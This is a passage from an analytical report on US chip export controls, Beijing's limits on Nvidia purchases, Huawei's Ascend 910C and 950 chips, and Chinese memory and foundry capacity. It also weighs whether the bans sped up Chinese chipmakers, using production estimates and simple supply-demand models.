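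Even a much smaller stockpile would support the point that Beijing was withholding approval, for which Reuters had other sources. Prices also support it. One person told Reuters that by the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $890,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. That increase is hard to reconcile with 凤凰网's report that Chinese buyers showed little interest in the H200, since the price should have fallen if they had lost interest. It also counts against Huang's explanation that sales were poor because China no longer needed Nvidia.

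### Why Beijing refused

Huang's best reply is that the American bans caused Beijing's refusal. On this view, Washington spent three years showing China that it could lose access to American chips at any moment, and then offered to sell again to a government that had learned to manage without them. If so, Huang could fairly blame Washington for both the bans and Beijing's restrictions.

The alternative is that Beijing would have pushed Nvidia out anyway once Chinese chips were good enough. Geopolitechs leaned towards this view when the H20 returned in July 2025, calling the restrictions on Nvidia "just an external factor" in a long effort to replace foreign chips. The Institute for Progress and Anthropic make similar arguments.

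The order of events supports Huang's claim. There is no public sign that Beijing told companies to avoid Nvidia's AI chips before the American controls of 2022, although it had wanted a domestic chip industry for years. It turned against the H20 in the summer of 2025, within weeks of Lutnick's remarks, and cited American proposals to track chips. But Chinese chips were improving over the same period. According to the Financial Times, the regulator banned the RTX Pro 6000D after officials had concluded that Chinese chips were at least as good as the ones Nvidia could sell in China. If Beijing had always planned to switch to domestic chips, it would have acted at about that point too.

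A better test is how Beijing treats American chips that Washington has not taken away. In December 2023 it issued purchasing guidelines that steered government agencies away from Intel and AMD processors for ordinary computers, which most Chinese customers could still buy freely. So Beijing was willing to replace an American chip without a ban on that chip to provoke it. The guidelines applied to government agencies, however, and companies such as Alibaba could go on buying Intel processors. By analogy, state-funded data centres would probably have had to give up Nvidia sooner or later whatever Washington did. It is less clear that Beijing would have given private companies the same order, and this is where the bans could have made the most difference. (The comparison isn't perfect, because by 2023 Beijing had already seen what happened to Huawei.)

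Beijing allows the H200 for training but steers inference to Chinese suppliers, a policy that fits two different motives. A government would do this to protect its own industry without crippling its AI companies. But a government that mainly feared another cut-off might do the same, accepting a small dependence on Nvidia only where it had no substitute.

Beijing's future decisions could help distinguish between the two motives. If it lets in fewer Nvidia chips as Huawei's output grows, while American policy stays the same, protection is the better explanation. Fear of a cut-off is the better explanation if Beijing lets in more chips after Washington makes a believable promise not to stop supplies. Washington has made no such promise, and either BIS or Congress could still stop H200 sales.

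On present evidence, the American bans probably led Beijing to act sooner and to restrict private companies as well as the state, but they did not give it the goal of replacing Nvidia. Huang is therefore partly right about the cause. The evidence gives less support to his remedy, because Beijing has reasons to keep limiting Nvidia's sales whichever motive matters more, and Washington can't remove those reasons just by approving more chips.

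## What Huawei can make and sell

Beijing can keep Nvidia out without crippling China's AI companies only if Chinese chips can replace Nvidia's, and Huawei is by far the largest Chinese supplier. Epoch AI, an American research organisation, estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it can't get enough memory.

### From the 910C to the 950

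Huawei's main AI chip in 2025 was the Ascend 910C. Tom's Hardware lists it at up to 800 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, which gives a TPP of 12,800, about four-fifths of the H200's. DeepSeek's researchers found that it performed 60% as well as Nvidia's H100, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. That is below the roughly 80% expected from its specifications, since the H100 has the same computing power as the H200.

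The next generation is the 950. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Huawei chairman Xu Zhijun, also known as Eric Xu, described two versions with the same processor but different memory (Xu, 2025). The two versions suit different stages of inference. A model first processes the user's whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. It then writes its answer piece by piece, which depends more on memory speed. Huawei designed the 950PR, with cheap and fairly slow memory, for processing the prompt, and the 950DT, with much faster memory, for writing the answer and for training.

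| Chip | TPP | Memory (GB) | Memory speed (GB/s) | Available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 96 | about 4,000 | early 2024 |
| Ascend 910C | 12,800 | 128 | 3,200 | early 2025 |
| Ascend 950PR | 8,000 | 128 | 1,600 | early 2026 |
| Ascend 950DT | 8,000 | 144 | 4,000 | due in late 2026 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,824 | 141 | about 4,800 | 2024 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 288 | 8,000 | 2025 |

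The 950 scores lower on the American measure than the chip it replaces, the 910C. Epoch AI reports that Huawei went from two pieces of silicon of about 665 square millimetres each to two of about 400, probably because smaller pieces are easier to make without defects. But the 950 can work directly with 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point numbers, which AI developers increasingly use. It runs a model in an 8-bit format at 1,000 trillion operations a second, while the 910C has to run the same model at 16 bits, at 800 trillion or fewer.

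Industry analysts told ABC News that the 950 series was roughly comparable to the H200 by some measures. The comparison is fair for the 950DT's memory, but the chip does only half as many operations a second as the H200. Nvidia's B300 does 6.75 times as many operations a second as a 950 at 4-bit precision. Epoch AI expects that gap to reach about 17.5 times in 2027, as Nvidia moves to its Rubin generation.

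Huawei sells a slightly cut-down 950PR on a card called the Atlas 350. The card uses 600 watts, 200 more than the H20, according to Tom's Hardware, though Huawei has not disclosed official power figures for the 950, according to TechRadar's *Huawei Ascend 950 vs Nvidia H200 vs AMD MI300 Instinct*. At 600 watts, the card delivers about 10 units of TPP per watt, compared with 6 for the H20 and 23 for the H200, which uses up to 700 watts. Huawei advertises 2.8 times the H20's performance, but TrendForce mentions a gain of at most 60% in generating images and other media. The card may well be slower than the H20 at writing text, because its memory delivers only 1,400 gigabytes a second. It could read the 70-gigabyte model from the earlier example 20 times a second, compared with 57 times for the H20.

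Huawei launched the 950PR in the first quarter of 2026, as promised. But in October Xu said that only small volumes had reached the market, and that the large 950DT system was still in testing. 虎嗅网's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026) reports that he expected large-scale deliveries at the end of the year or in early 2027, so Huawei may narrowly miss its fourth-quarter target. Huawei has also brought forward the Ascend 960, which Xu's 2025 plan scheduled for late 2027. The 960DT is now due in the first quarter of that year and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). If Huawei keeps to this schedule, the 950DT will be its best chip for only a few months.

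### Linking thousands of weaker chips

Xu admits that a single Ascend chip lags behind Nvidia's but says Huawei compensates by connecting many of them, according to Yicai Global's *China's Huawei to Debut Flagship Supernode at WAIC*. When a model is too big for one chip, developers spread it over several, which must constantly exchange results. If the links between them are slow, the chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

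Nvidia joins 72 chips in one rack with copper cables. Each chip can send 900 gigabytes a second to the others, even when all 72 are sending at once, but only 100 gigabytes a second between racks. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, from 2025, joins 384 of its 910C chips across 16 racks at 400 gigabytes a second each. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, judged Huawei to be a generation behind in chips but this system to be arguably a generation ahead of anything Nvidia or AMD then sold. By September 2026 Huawei had shipped more than 1,000 linked systems to over 370 customers, up from about 300 systems and 20 customers a year before.

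The Atlas 950 SuperPoD is much larger, with up to 8,192 of the 950DT. Xu said it would have 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's coming Rubin system, which has 72 chips. His comparison also shows how much weaker each of Huawei's chips is:

- Huawei's chips for each Nvidia chip: 8,192 ÷ 72 ≈ 114
- Computing power of one Rubin chip, measured in 950DTs: 114 ÷ 6.7 ≈ 17

Huawei can't give 8,192 chips full-speed connections to one another. According to Epoch AI, it puts 64 chips in each rack and 1,024 in each pod, then connects eight pods. Data travelling between distant chips passes through shared links, which can become congested. Huawei's link speed figure therefore measures how much data a chip can send into the network, not how much reaches a distant chip. The system should work well if the software keeps most traffic between nearby chips, but Huawei hasn't published measurements of how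 well the software does this.

Of the SuperPoD's 160 cabinets, 32 contain only communications gear. Copper cables can connect two cabinets at most, so Huawei uses optical links, which need a module at each end to turn electrical signals into light and back. A standard design for its 960 system would need 48,000 of these modules for 4,096 chips, or about 12 per chip. Huawei plans to use 5,500 larger units instead and says this will save more than 550 kilowatts, or about 134 watts per chip.

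The chips use far more electricity than the links. If a 950DT draws 600 watts like the Atlas 350, 8,192 of them need 4.9 megawatts. About 1,200 B300s, at up to 1,400 watts each, could do the same amount of 4-bit arithmetic with 1.7 megawatts. But at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra 3.2 megawatts would cost about $2.2 million a year, while the 950DTs would cost around $300 million at recent prices. A Chinese company with access to enough power can easily afford the extra electricity, but it may have more trouble getting 8,192 chips.

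### The tightest step in production

An Ascend chip needs processor silicon and memory, which a packaging company joins. SMIC now makes much of the silicon. Export controls stop it from buying the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that TSMC uses to print the finest patterns, so it has to use older deep ultraviolet machines and expose some layers several times, which is slower and wastes more silicon. Epoch AI estimates that SMIC's best process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin. Chinese companies are developing their own EUV machines, but Epoch AI doesn't expect them to be ready before 2030.

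Defects are scattered more or less evenly over a wafer, the disc of silicon on which a foundry prints chips, so a large piece is more likely to contain one. Epoch AI gives the example of a Huawei phone processor of 137 square millimetres, with an assumed yield (the share that work) of 70%. At the same density of defects, the two Ascend generations would compare as follows:

| | Size of each piece | Pieces per wafer | Yield | Working pieces | Chips (two pieces each) |
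|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910C | 665 mm² | about 80 | 18% | 14 | 7 |
| 950 | 400 mm² | about 143 | 35% | 50 | 25 |

The 950 has less than two-thirds of the 910C's computing power, but Huawei would get more than three times as many chips from each wafer. Making a million 950s would take 40,000 wafers, or about 3,300 a month over a year. SemiAnalysis conservatively estimated SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026, and concluded that SMIC could supply more than enough silicon for Ascend.

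But Yu Chengdong, a senior Huawei executive, said in September 2026 that China's advanced chip factories could not keep up with demand from both phones and AI, 虎嗅网 reported. Either SemiAnalysis overestimated SMIC's capacity or yields are much worse than in this example. McGuire also blames SMIC for the small number of Ascend chips, but he does not claim that silicon is the only obstacle. Most of the recent evidence points to memory.

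Huawei was able to put off both problems by using foreign parts. A teardown of the 910C showed processor silicon from TSMC and HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix. According to Epoch AI, Huawei got around US rules in 2024 by obtaining about $500 million worth of TSMC wafers through another company. Chinese firms also bought about 13 million stacks of HBM before the December 2024 restrictions took effect, enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs at eight stacks each. Huawei's rapid growth in 2025 is therefore weak evidence of what China can make by itself. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

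China's main supplier of HBM is the memory company CXMT. SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT will raise the number of wafers it uses for HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026. Many of those wafers will produce little usable memory. When CXMT was about to start making HBM3E, the type used in the H200, just over 20% of its output was usable, according to ServerNews' *Китайская CXMT начнёт производство передовой памяти HBM3E* (2026), which cites Reuters.

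Huawei says the 950 uses its own memory, but it only designs that memory and another company has to make it. Increasing production therefore depends on that company too, although Wccftech took Huawei's statement to mean it would have no trouble. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR uses something closer to the low-power memory in phones and laptops, which CXMT makes in large quantities, rather than true HBM. That would explain both its low speed and why Huawei could launch it first. The 950DT needs true HBM. Huawei is due to present an HBM design at a conference in February 2027, according to すまほん!!'s *米規制で入手しにくい部品を自前で。ファーウェイ、AI用メモリー「HBM」新設計* (2026), but a good design won't fix CXMT's yield.

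For the 960DT, Huawei appears to be counting on foreign memory again. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) describes a report by The Information that Huawei has told some customers the chip will mostly use Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and has asked some of them to find that memory themselves. Smugglers exploit the American exemption for memory packaged with a processor. They attach HBM to a processor too weak to be useful, ship the package to Hong Kong and carry it across the border. Workshops then heat it until the memory comes off, which ruins many of the stacks. The Information relied on unnamed dealers and could not say how much memory arrives this way. Both Korean companies say they comply with the export rules, and SK Hynix says it has not supplied Huawei since 2020.

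Rising prices suggest that the shortage is real. A Shenzhen broker told The Information that the price of a unit of HBM3E had gone from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year. A 950DT has room for four units, so its memory would cost $16,000 at that price. Huawei has raised its indicated price for a 950DT card by 20% to 50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan ($37,000), according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Epoch AI had assumed a price of $20,000, which would give the 950DT as much memory speed per dollar as a $40,000 B300. At the new price, it offers a little over half as much as the B300.

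### Output in 2025 and 2026

Early forecasts of Huawei's 2025 output were too low. Epoch AI cited a reported target of 400,000 Ascend 910s of all types, and CEO Insights Asia (2025) gave about 300,000 for the 910C alone. Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei made 800,000 chips that year, close to the 812,000 IDC counted as shipped in China. Nvidia sold 4.5 million worldwide.

For 2026 Epoch AI's median estimate is 1.5 million, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. It arrived at this by working out how many chips each of Huawei's sources of memory could support:

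| Chip | Units in 2026 | Where the memory comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or obtained through smuggling |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

The Wall Street Journal has reported that Huawei itself expects to ship 1.5 million, and in late 2025 CEO Insights Asia put its goal at up to 1.6 million. These figures are partly plans, so Huawei may fall short. It shipped 572,000 in China in the first half of the year, according to IDC, and would have to ship over 900,000 in the second half to reach 1.5 million. Half of Epoch AI's total is 950PRs, whose number is based on a reported production plan, and Xu's comment about small volumes came as late as October. The estimate for smuggled memory is the least certain. Epoch AI derived it from unusual jumps in the revenue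 of two distributors and calls it highly speculative.

To compare total computing power, Epoch AI converts every chip into H100s. A 950 counts as about half an H100 and a 910C as about four-fifths:

- 950s: 1,070,000 × 0.505 ≈ 540,000
- 910Cs: 430,000 × 0.8 ≈ 340,000
- Total: about 880,000

Nvidia's total for 2026 is 23 million, so Huawei's share is 3.8%, close to McGuire's estimate of 4%. The top of Epoch AI's range is 6%. Epoch AI and McGuire differ more on absolute numbers. McGuire's figures imply that all Chinese chipmakers together would make the equivalent of 400,000 H200s in 2026, less than half of what Epoch AI expects from Huawei alone. If Epoch AI is right, adding a million imported H200s to Huawei's output would slightly more than double it. That is a large increase, but far less than McGuire's 250% for the whole country.

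Without foreign memory, Huawei would lose all the 910Cs and a quarter of the 950DTs. The remaining 990,000 chips would equal about 500,000 H100s, or roughly 2% of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI also estimates that with Chinese HBM alone, and leaving out the 950PR, Huawei could make about 0.5% of Nvidia's output in 2026 and 1% in 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese suppliers could provide in 2028, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

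These comparisons are with Nvidia's worldwide output, most of which goes to customers outside China. They show how far Huawei is from replacing Nvidia globally, but Huawei can still lead in China because Nvidia now sells so little there.

### Who leads in China by computing power

IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia units and 572,000 Huawei units in the first half of 2026, TechNode reported. Multiplying units by TPP could put Huawei ahead, depending on which chips Nvidia's units were. This comparison assumes that half of Huawei's units were 910Cs and half 950PRs, for an average TPP of 10,400. It considers two possibilities for Nvidia: all its units were H20s, or half were H20s and half H200s, for an average of 9,096. Dividing each total TPP by the H200's 15,824 converts it to an equivalent number of H200s.

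| | Calculation | Equivalent in H200s |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 572,000 × 10,400 ÷ 15,824 | 376,000 |
| Nvidia, all H20s | 678,000 × 2,368 ÷ 15,824 | 101,000 |
| Nvidia, half H20s and half H200s | 678,000 × 9,096 ÷ 15,824 | 390,000 |

Huawei has nearly four times as much computing power as Nvidia under the first assumption, and slightly less under the second. The second is very unlikely, because at $25,000 each, 339,000 H200s would have cost about $8.5 billion, more than nine times the most Nvidia can have earned from H200s in China in the six months to July.

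A more generous but still realistic assumption is that Nvidia sold 36,000 H200s, the most its revenue would allow, and that all its other units had processing performance just below the licence limit of 4,800. That gives the equivalent of 231,000 H200s, well short of Huawei's total. Nvidia would match Huawei only if IDC's count included about 74,000 smuggled B200s. So Huawei very probably supplied China with more computing power than Nvidia did in those six months.

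Nvidia has a better chance of being ahead on total memory speed. If all its units were H20s, which can each read 4,000 gigabytes a second, their combined speed was twice that of Huawei's chips, which averaged 2,400 each. But if they were mostly workstation and gaming cards, as Nvidia's revenue suggests, Huawei was probably ahead here too. Even Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000, one of the best workstation cards, reads only 1,600 gigabytes a second.

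### CANN and training on Ascend

Huawei released CANN, its equivalent of CUDA, in 2018. Epoch AI considers it years behind CUDA, so Ascend chips do less useful work than their specifications suggest. The hardware was part of the difficulty, because earlier Ascend chips applied one instruction at a time to a long block of data, which is efficient but hard to program and doesn't fit software written for Nvidia. The 950 can also run many small threads in parallel, as CUDA programs do. According to Wccftech, the new version of CANN made the 950PR much more attractive to buyers, and ByteDance and Alibaba planned to order it.

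Huawei also promised in 2025 to publish most of CANN's code. On 30 September 2026 DeepSeek released software that lets developers use the same Python commands on Nvidia and Ascend chips. They still have to tune and test a model on each, but they have less code to rewrite. This makes it easier to leave CUDA, as Huang fears, but also to return to it.

Huawei counted only 5,270 monthly active Ascend developers in September 2026, while Nvidia counts its CUDA developers in the millions. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Nvidia's includes people who registered but may rarely use the software. Even so, Huawei has attracted only a tiny fraction of the Chinese developers Huang wants to keep.

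Training demands more of chips than inference does, because thousands of them have to work together for weeks without serious faults. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that leading Chinese labs still rely largely on Nvidia for training and use more Chinese chips to run the finished models.

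Large-scale training on Ascend is possible, however. Huawei reported in 2025 that it had trained its own Pangu Ultra, a model with 135 billion weights, on about 8,000 Ascend chips, and a version with 718 billion weights on about 6,000. But few customers have Huawei's expertise with the chips. The 950DT is the first new-generation chip that Huawei built for training, so it should give a better idea of how well other companies can train models on Ascend. DeepSeek, its best-known buyer, won't provide that evidence, because it plans to use at least 160,000 of them in Inner Mongolia to run models. That is half of the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

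### Revenue and sales abroad

Huang told CNBC in May 2026 that Huawei had had a record year, which is slightly wrong for the company as a whole. Huawei's revenue peaked at 891 billion yuan in 2020, fell to 637 billion in 2021 after the loss of TSMC's chips badly damaged its phone business, and recovered to about 880 billion in 2025, its second-highest total.

Huang was almost certainly right about AI chips, although Huawei doesn't publish Ascend's revenue. If Huawei charged the same prices as Cambricon, the 812,000 Ascend units IDC counted for 2025 would have brought in about 50 billion yuan, roughly 6% of Huawei's revenue. Huawei still depends far more on phones and telecoms equipment, so its overall results are a poor guide to how the bans on AI chips affected it.

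Huang's claim that Huawei has begun exporting its technology is true of telecoms equipment, which it has sold around the world for decades. There is much less evidence of AI chip exports. Huawei presented the Atlas 950 SuperPoD to foreign customers at a trade fair in Barcelona in March (Huawei, 2026), and The Straits Times mentions Malaysia and Egypt as markets Huawei is exploring. Malaysia has been considering Ascend chips for a national AI programme. In May 2025 one of its deputy ministers announced a plan to install 3,000 of them, but her office soon withdrew the remarks.

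Foreign buyers also face a legal risk. That same month, the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world could violate American export rules, because Huawei had probably relied on American technology to make them.

Supply is the bigger obstacle to exports for now. Xu said in October 2026 that Ascend production was far from meeting demand in China and that Huawei had no plans for a full-scale expansion abroad, according to 虎嗅网. Exporting chips now would make Chinese customers wait longer. No large foreign sale of Ascend chips is publicly known, though a few foreign projects could still matter politically, and Huawei may export more once it has enough memory.

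## Whether the bans sped up Chinese chipmakers

Huang told reporters in May 2025 that export controls had given Chinese chipmakers "the spirit, the energy, and the government support to accelerate their development", according to Quartz. If he is right, Huawei and its Chinese competitors would be smaller today if Washington had let Nvidia keep selling in China. But Huawei can't make enough Ascend chips for its existing customers, so gaining more customers wouldn't by itself increase its sales. Whether the bans helped Chinese chipmakers sell more therefore depends on whether demand or production limited their sales at a given time.

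### Chinese AI chips before October 2022

As Anthropic points out, China's national chip fund of 2014 and its Made in China 2025 plan both predate the US restrictions. The plan aimed to make 70% of core components and key materials in China by 2025. The fund raised about 139 billion yuan in its first round, about 204 billion in its second, in October 2019, and about 344 billion in its third, in May 2024 ($47.5 billion, according to CSIS's *Collateral Damage*). The second round was 47% larger than the first and the third was 69% larger than the second, so state support was already growing before the 2022 bans and grew faster afterwards. However, the fund invests mostly in factories and equipment, and much less in companies that design AI chips.

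Huawei announced its first Ascend chips in October 2018, seven months before the US government blacklisted it. The Ascend 910, which went on sale in August 2019, could do 256 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, giving it a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,096. That was about twice the TPP of Nvidia's best data-centre chip at the time, the V100. So Huawei had competitive hardware while Chinese companies could still buy anything Nvidia made, and most of them bought from Nvidia. This supports Huang's view that Huawei lacked customers more than ability. But TSMC made the 910, and Huawei lost access to TSMC in 2020.

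Several other Chinese AI chipmakers existed before October 2022. Cambricon dates from 2016, Biren from 2019, and Moore Threads and MetaX from 2020. Baidu and Alibaba had announced AI chips by the end of 2019. The 2022 bans can't have created these companies, but Biren, Moore Threads and MetaX started after the US blacklisted Huawei in May 2019, which showed how easily a Chinese company could lose its American suppliers. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* dates the new era of restrictions to that decision. Treating everything before October 2022 as China's own initiative may therefore underestimate the effect of American policy.

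### When an Nvidia sale displaces a Chinese one

A simple model shows when Nvidia's sales take business from Chinese chipmakers. It assumes that buyers prefer Nvidia's chips and buy Chinese ones to meet the rest of their needs:

Chinese makers' sales = the smaller of (total demand − Nvidia's sales) and (what Chinese factories can make)

Suppose Chinese buyers want 4 million chips a year, and Nvidia is allowed to sell them 1 million. These numbers are invented.

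| | Chinese capacity of 2 million | Chinese capacity of 3.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese sales without Nvidia | 2 million | 3.5 million |
| Demand left after Nvidia's sales | 3 million | 3 million |
| Chinese sales with Nvidia | 2 million | 3 million |
| Chinese sales displaced | 0 | 0.5 million |

With the lower capacity, buyers are short of 2 million chips, and Nvidia's 1 million chips fill only half the gap. With the higher capacity, they are short of 500,000, so the other 500,000 Nvidia chips replace Chinese ones. Nvidia hurts its Chinese competitors only to the extent that its sales exceed the shortage.

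### Which case fits 2025 and 2026

The evidence from 2026 mostly fits the low-capacity case. *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reported in August that buyers could no longer get the 910C and that Chinese chips still could not fully replace the H200. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes SMIC's limited capacity as a more immediate problem than chip design. If 15 companies are competing for the same factory, an order that one of them loses to Nvidia frees production for another, so total Chinese output may not fall.

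China Economic Review reported that Cambricon raised the indicated price of its next chip by 20% to 30% in two months, and that MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX made similar increases. The companies were partly passing on the cost of memory, but they could not have done so if customers had plenty of alternatives.

Estimates of total demand also suggest a large shortage. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026) cites a Chinese think tank's estimate that China supplied 6% of the world's AI chips by value in the first half of 2026 and accounted for 20% to 30% of demand. If so, Chinese chipmakers covered at most 30% of their home market, and foreign companies could have sold more than twice as much there as the Chinese did without displacing Chinese sales. *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors* (Castellano, 2026) cites a Reuters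 report that Chinese customers had expressed interest in more than six million Nvidia cards. These were not firm orders, and some buyers may have asked several sellers for the same cards. But if only a sixth of that interest was demand that Chinese suppliers couldn't meet, Nvidia could have sold a million cards without taking sales from them.

Inventories are the main evidence on the other side. At the end of September 2026, Moore Threads held 3.36 billion yuan of inventory, more than its revenue for the first nine months of the year, according to 第一财经's *摩尔线程第三季度扭亏，季度末存货超过前三季度营收* (2026). Cambricon held 11.67 billion yuan, also more than its nine-month revenue. Companies that could sell every chip they made wouldn't normally hold this much inventory. However, inventories include wafers, memory and half-finished products. 中国证券报's *国产AI芯片龙头，业绩同比增长147%，存货超百亿元* (2026) interprets Cambricon's inventory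 as an effort to secure parts and factory capacity, which would fit with the 3.04 billion yuan it had paid suppliers in advance. Cambricon's own customers had paid it only 141 million yuan in advance, about 4% of a quarter's revenue, which is surprisingly little if they badly needed its chips.

Production seems to have limited Huawei's sales in 2025, since it shipped about as many chips as Epoch AI thinks it made. It is less clear what limited the smaller companies. Moore Threads had revenue of only about 83 million yuan in the third quarter of 2025, when Beijing was already telling companies to avoid the H20. Either it had few chips to sell or buyers didn't want them even with Nvidia mostly gone.

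The model also treats all chips alike. An H200 bought for training a large model may not compete with any Chinese chip, while the H20 competed directly with Chinese chips for inference. Renewed H20 sales would therefore probably have displaced more Chinese chips per Nvidia chip sold than H200 sales would.

### Bans on chips and bans on machines

Allowing a million H200s into China today is a much smaller change than never having restricted anything. A model of a world without any restrictions has to account for those on chipmaking machines, foundries and memory, which reduce what Chinese companies can make. Suppose demand is again 4 million, Nvidia would sell 3 million without a ban on its chips, and the restrictions on machines and memory cut Chinese capacity from 3.5 million to 2 million.

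| Policy | Demand left for Chinese makers | Chinese capacity | Chinese sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bans | 1 million | 3.5 million | 1 million |
| Ban on Nvidia's chips only | 4 million | 3.5 million | 3.5 million |
| Ban on machines and memory only | 1 million | 2 million | 1 million |
| Both bans | 4 million | 2 million | 2 million |

With these numbers, Huang and McGuire are both right. Huang in effect compares the last row with the first, which shows that Chinese chipmakers' sales doubled, and concludes that American policy helped them. McGuire concludes that the restrictions on machines are holding them back, because he compares the last row with the second, where they sell 3.5 million without those restrictions.

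The result changes if Nvidia would have sold fewer chips without the bans. If it had sold only 1.5 million, Chinese companies would have sold 2.5 million, and the two bans together would have reduced their sales by 500,000. But Nvidia once had about 95% of the market, so it would probably have kept enough of it for the bans to have raised Chinese sales overall.

It is less certain that the bans sped up Huawei than that they sped up the other Chinese chipmakers. Without any bans, Huawei could still have used TSMC, whose newer processes would have made Huawei's chips faster and more attractive to Nvidia's customers. The smaller companies Biren, Cambricon and Moore Threads also lost manufacturers, but each gained potential customers within about the same year. In October 2022 Bloomberg reported that TSMC had suspended production for Biren, which had unveiled its first big chip two months earlier.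 BIS blacklisted Cambricon that December, and Biren and Moore Threads in October 2023.

When Beijing tells companies to avoid Nvidia, it affects the figures in the table the same way an American chip ban does. So some of the sales Chinese chipmakers have gained since August 2025 result from Chinese policy rather than the American bans, unless the bans caused that policy.

### Growth among the smaller chipmakers

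Nine of the eleven Chinese suppliers that IDC tracks shipped more chips in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, TechNode reported. The whole market grew only about 6%, so most of their gains corresponded to Nvidia's losses. Such slow growth during an AI boom is another sign of a shortage.

The table gives results for January to September 2026. The Moore Threads figures come from *摩尔线程Q3营收同比增长1773.9%，归母净利润4926万元扭亏为盈* (卜, 2026), and the others from 中国证券报.

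| Company | Revenue (billion yuan) | Growth in a year | Net profit (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hygon | 14.96 | 58% | 2.85 |
| Cambricon | 9.53 | 107% | 3.72 |
| Moore Threads | 3.29 | 319% | 0.04 |
| MetaX (company forecast) | 2.54–3.11 | 106–151% | 0.59–0.72 |

Biren's first-half revenue was nearly 21 times that of a year earlier, according to *演算能力に注文殺到！* (2026) in the state newspaper People's Daily. Such growth looks dramatic because the companies started with so little revenue. Moore Threads' third-quarter revenue rose by 1,774%, but only to 1.55 billion yuan. Together, the four companies in the table took in about 14.5 billion yuan ($2.2 billion) more revenue than in the same months of 2025. That is around 6% of what Huang's $50 billion market would be worth over nine months, and it includes revenue from Hygon, which also sells ordinary processors.

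The timing of Cambricon's growth does not closely match that of the American bans. Its revenue was 729 million yuan in 2022 and 709 million in 2023, so it gained nothing visible from the first ban on the A100. Nvidia was still selling the A800 and H800 for most of that time, and Cambricon was on the blacklist. In the last quarter of 2024, Cambricon's revenue jumped to 989 million yuan, more than in all of 2023. The H20 was still legal then, so the April 2025 licence requirement can't have started the boom. Chinese officials had begun advising companies to choose domestic chips a few months earlier. Buyers may also have expected more American restrictions, in which case the bans helped Cambricon before they took effect.

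### Research money, investors and software

The model compares sales at a single moment, so it leaves out slower effects on research, investment and software.

Cambricon has put part of its sales revenue into research. *AI芯片需求持续释放，寒武纪Q3营收同比增长104.47%，净利润增147.74%* (李, 2026) reports that it spent 1.23 billion yuan on research in the first nine months of 2026, up 45%. Revenue grew faster, so research fell from about 18% of revenue to 13%. Government grants came to about 123 million yuan, a tenth of research spending. Cambricon now relies far more on customers than on direct subsidies, which supports Huang's emphasis on lost sales. Yicai Global's *Cambricon Announces Record Third-Quarter Results Amid AI Boom* (2026) reports that the company has set a target of at least 100 billion yuan in revenue for 2026 to 2028 combined. If its last quarter of 2026 matches its third, it will need about 43 billion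 yuan in each of the next two years, more than three times its 2026 revenue. It can't reach that without far more manufacturing capacity.

Moore Threads relies more on investors. It spent 1.34 billion yuan on research in the same nine months, about 41% of its revenue, and has spent almost 6.5 billion yuan since 2022, according to 杨 (2026), in *摩尔线程2026年第三季度营收达15.5亿元，同比增长1773.9%*. Its Shanghai listing in December 2025 raised about 8 billion yuan, more than that total, and the shares rose more than fivefold on their first day. The American banks Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan are among the larger holders of its freely tradable shares, 卜 reports. MetaX raised about 4.2 billion yuan in Shanghai the same month, and Biren raised about HK$5.6 billion ($700 million) in Hong Kong in January 2026. The bans made these companies easier to sell to investors because their strongest competitor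 was largely shut out. But AI shares were rising in many countries, and investors might have backed Chinese chipmakers anyway.

Chinese chipmakers lose some of this money to the memory restrictions. They increasingly buy high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on grey markets, at several times what international buyers pay, according to AsiaAI.FYI's *China's AI Chip Price Surge* (2026). Moore Threads' gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, fell from about 62% to 54% in a year. The company does not explain the fall, which could also come from selling a different mix of products.

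Restrictions on memory can also create customers for Chinese memory makers. Zhang reports that CXMT earned 118.7 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, about seven times as much as a year before. Most of that probably came from a general memory shortage that has raised prices since 2025. CXMT now has a lot of money to spend on improving its HBM, and if it succeeds, every Chinese AI chipmaker will want to buy it. Over several years, the restrictions on machines and memory could therefore raise Chinese capacity as well as limit it. Castellano's scenario of nearly 10 million Chinese accelerators a year by 2030 depends on something like this, because Chinese companies shipped at most 1.33 million in the first half of 2026.

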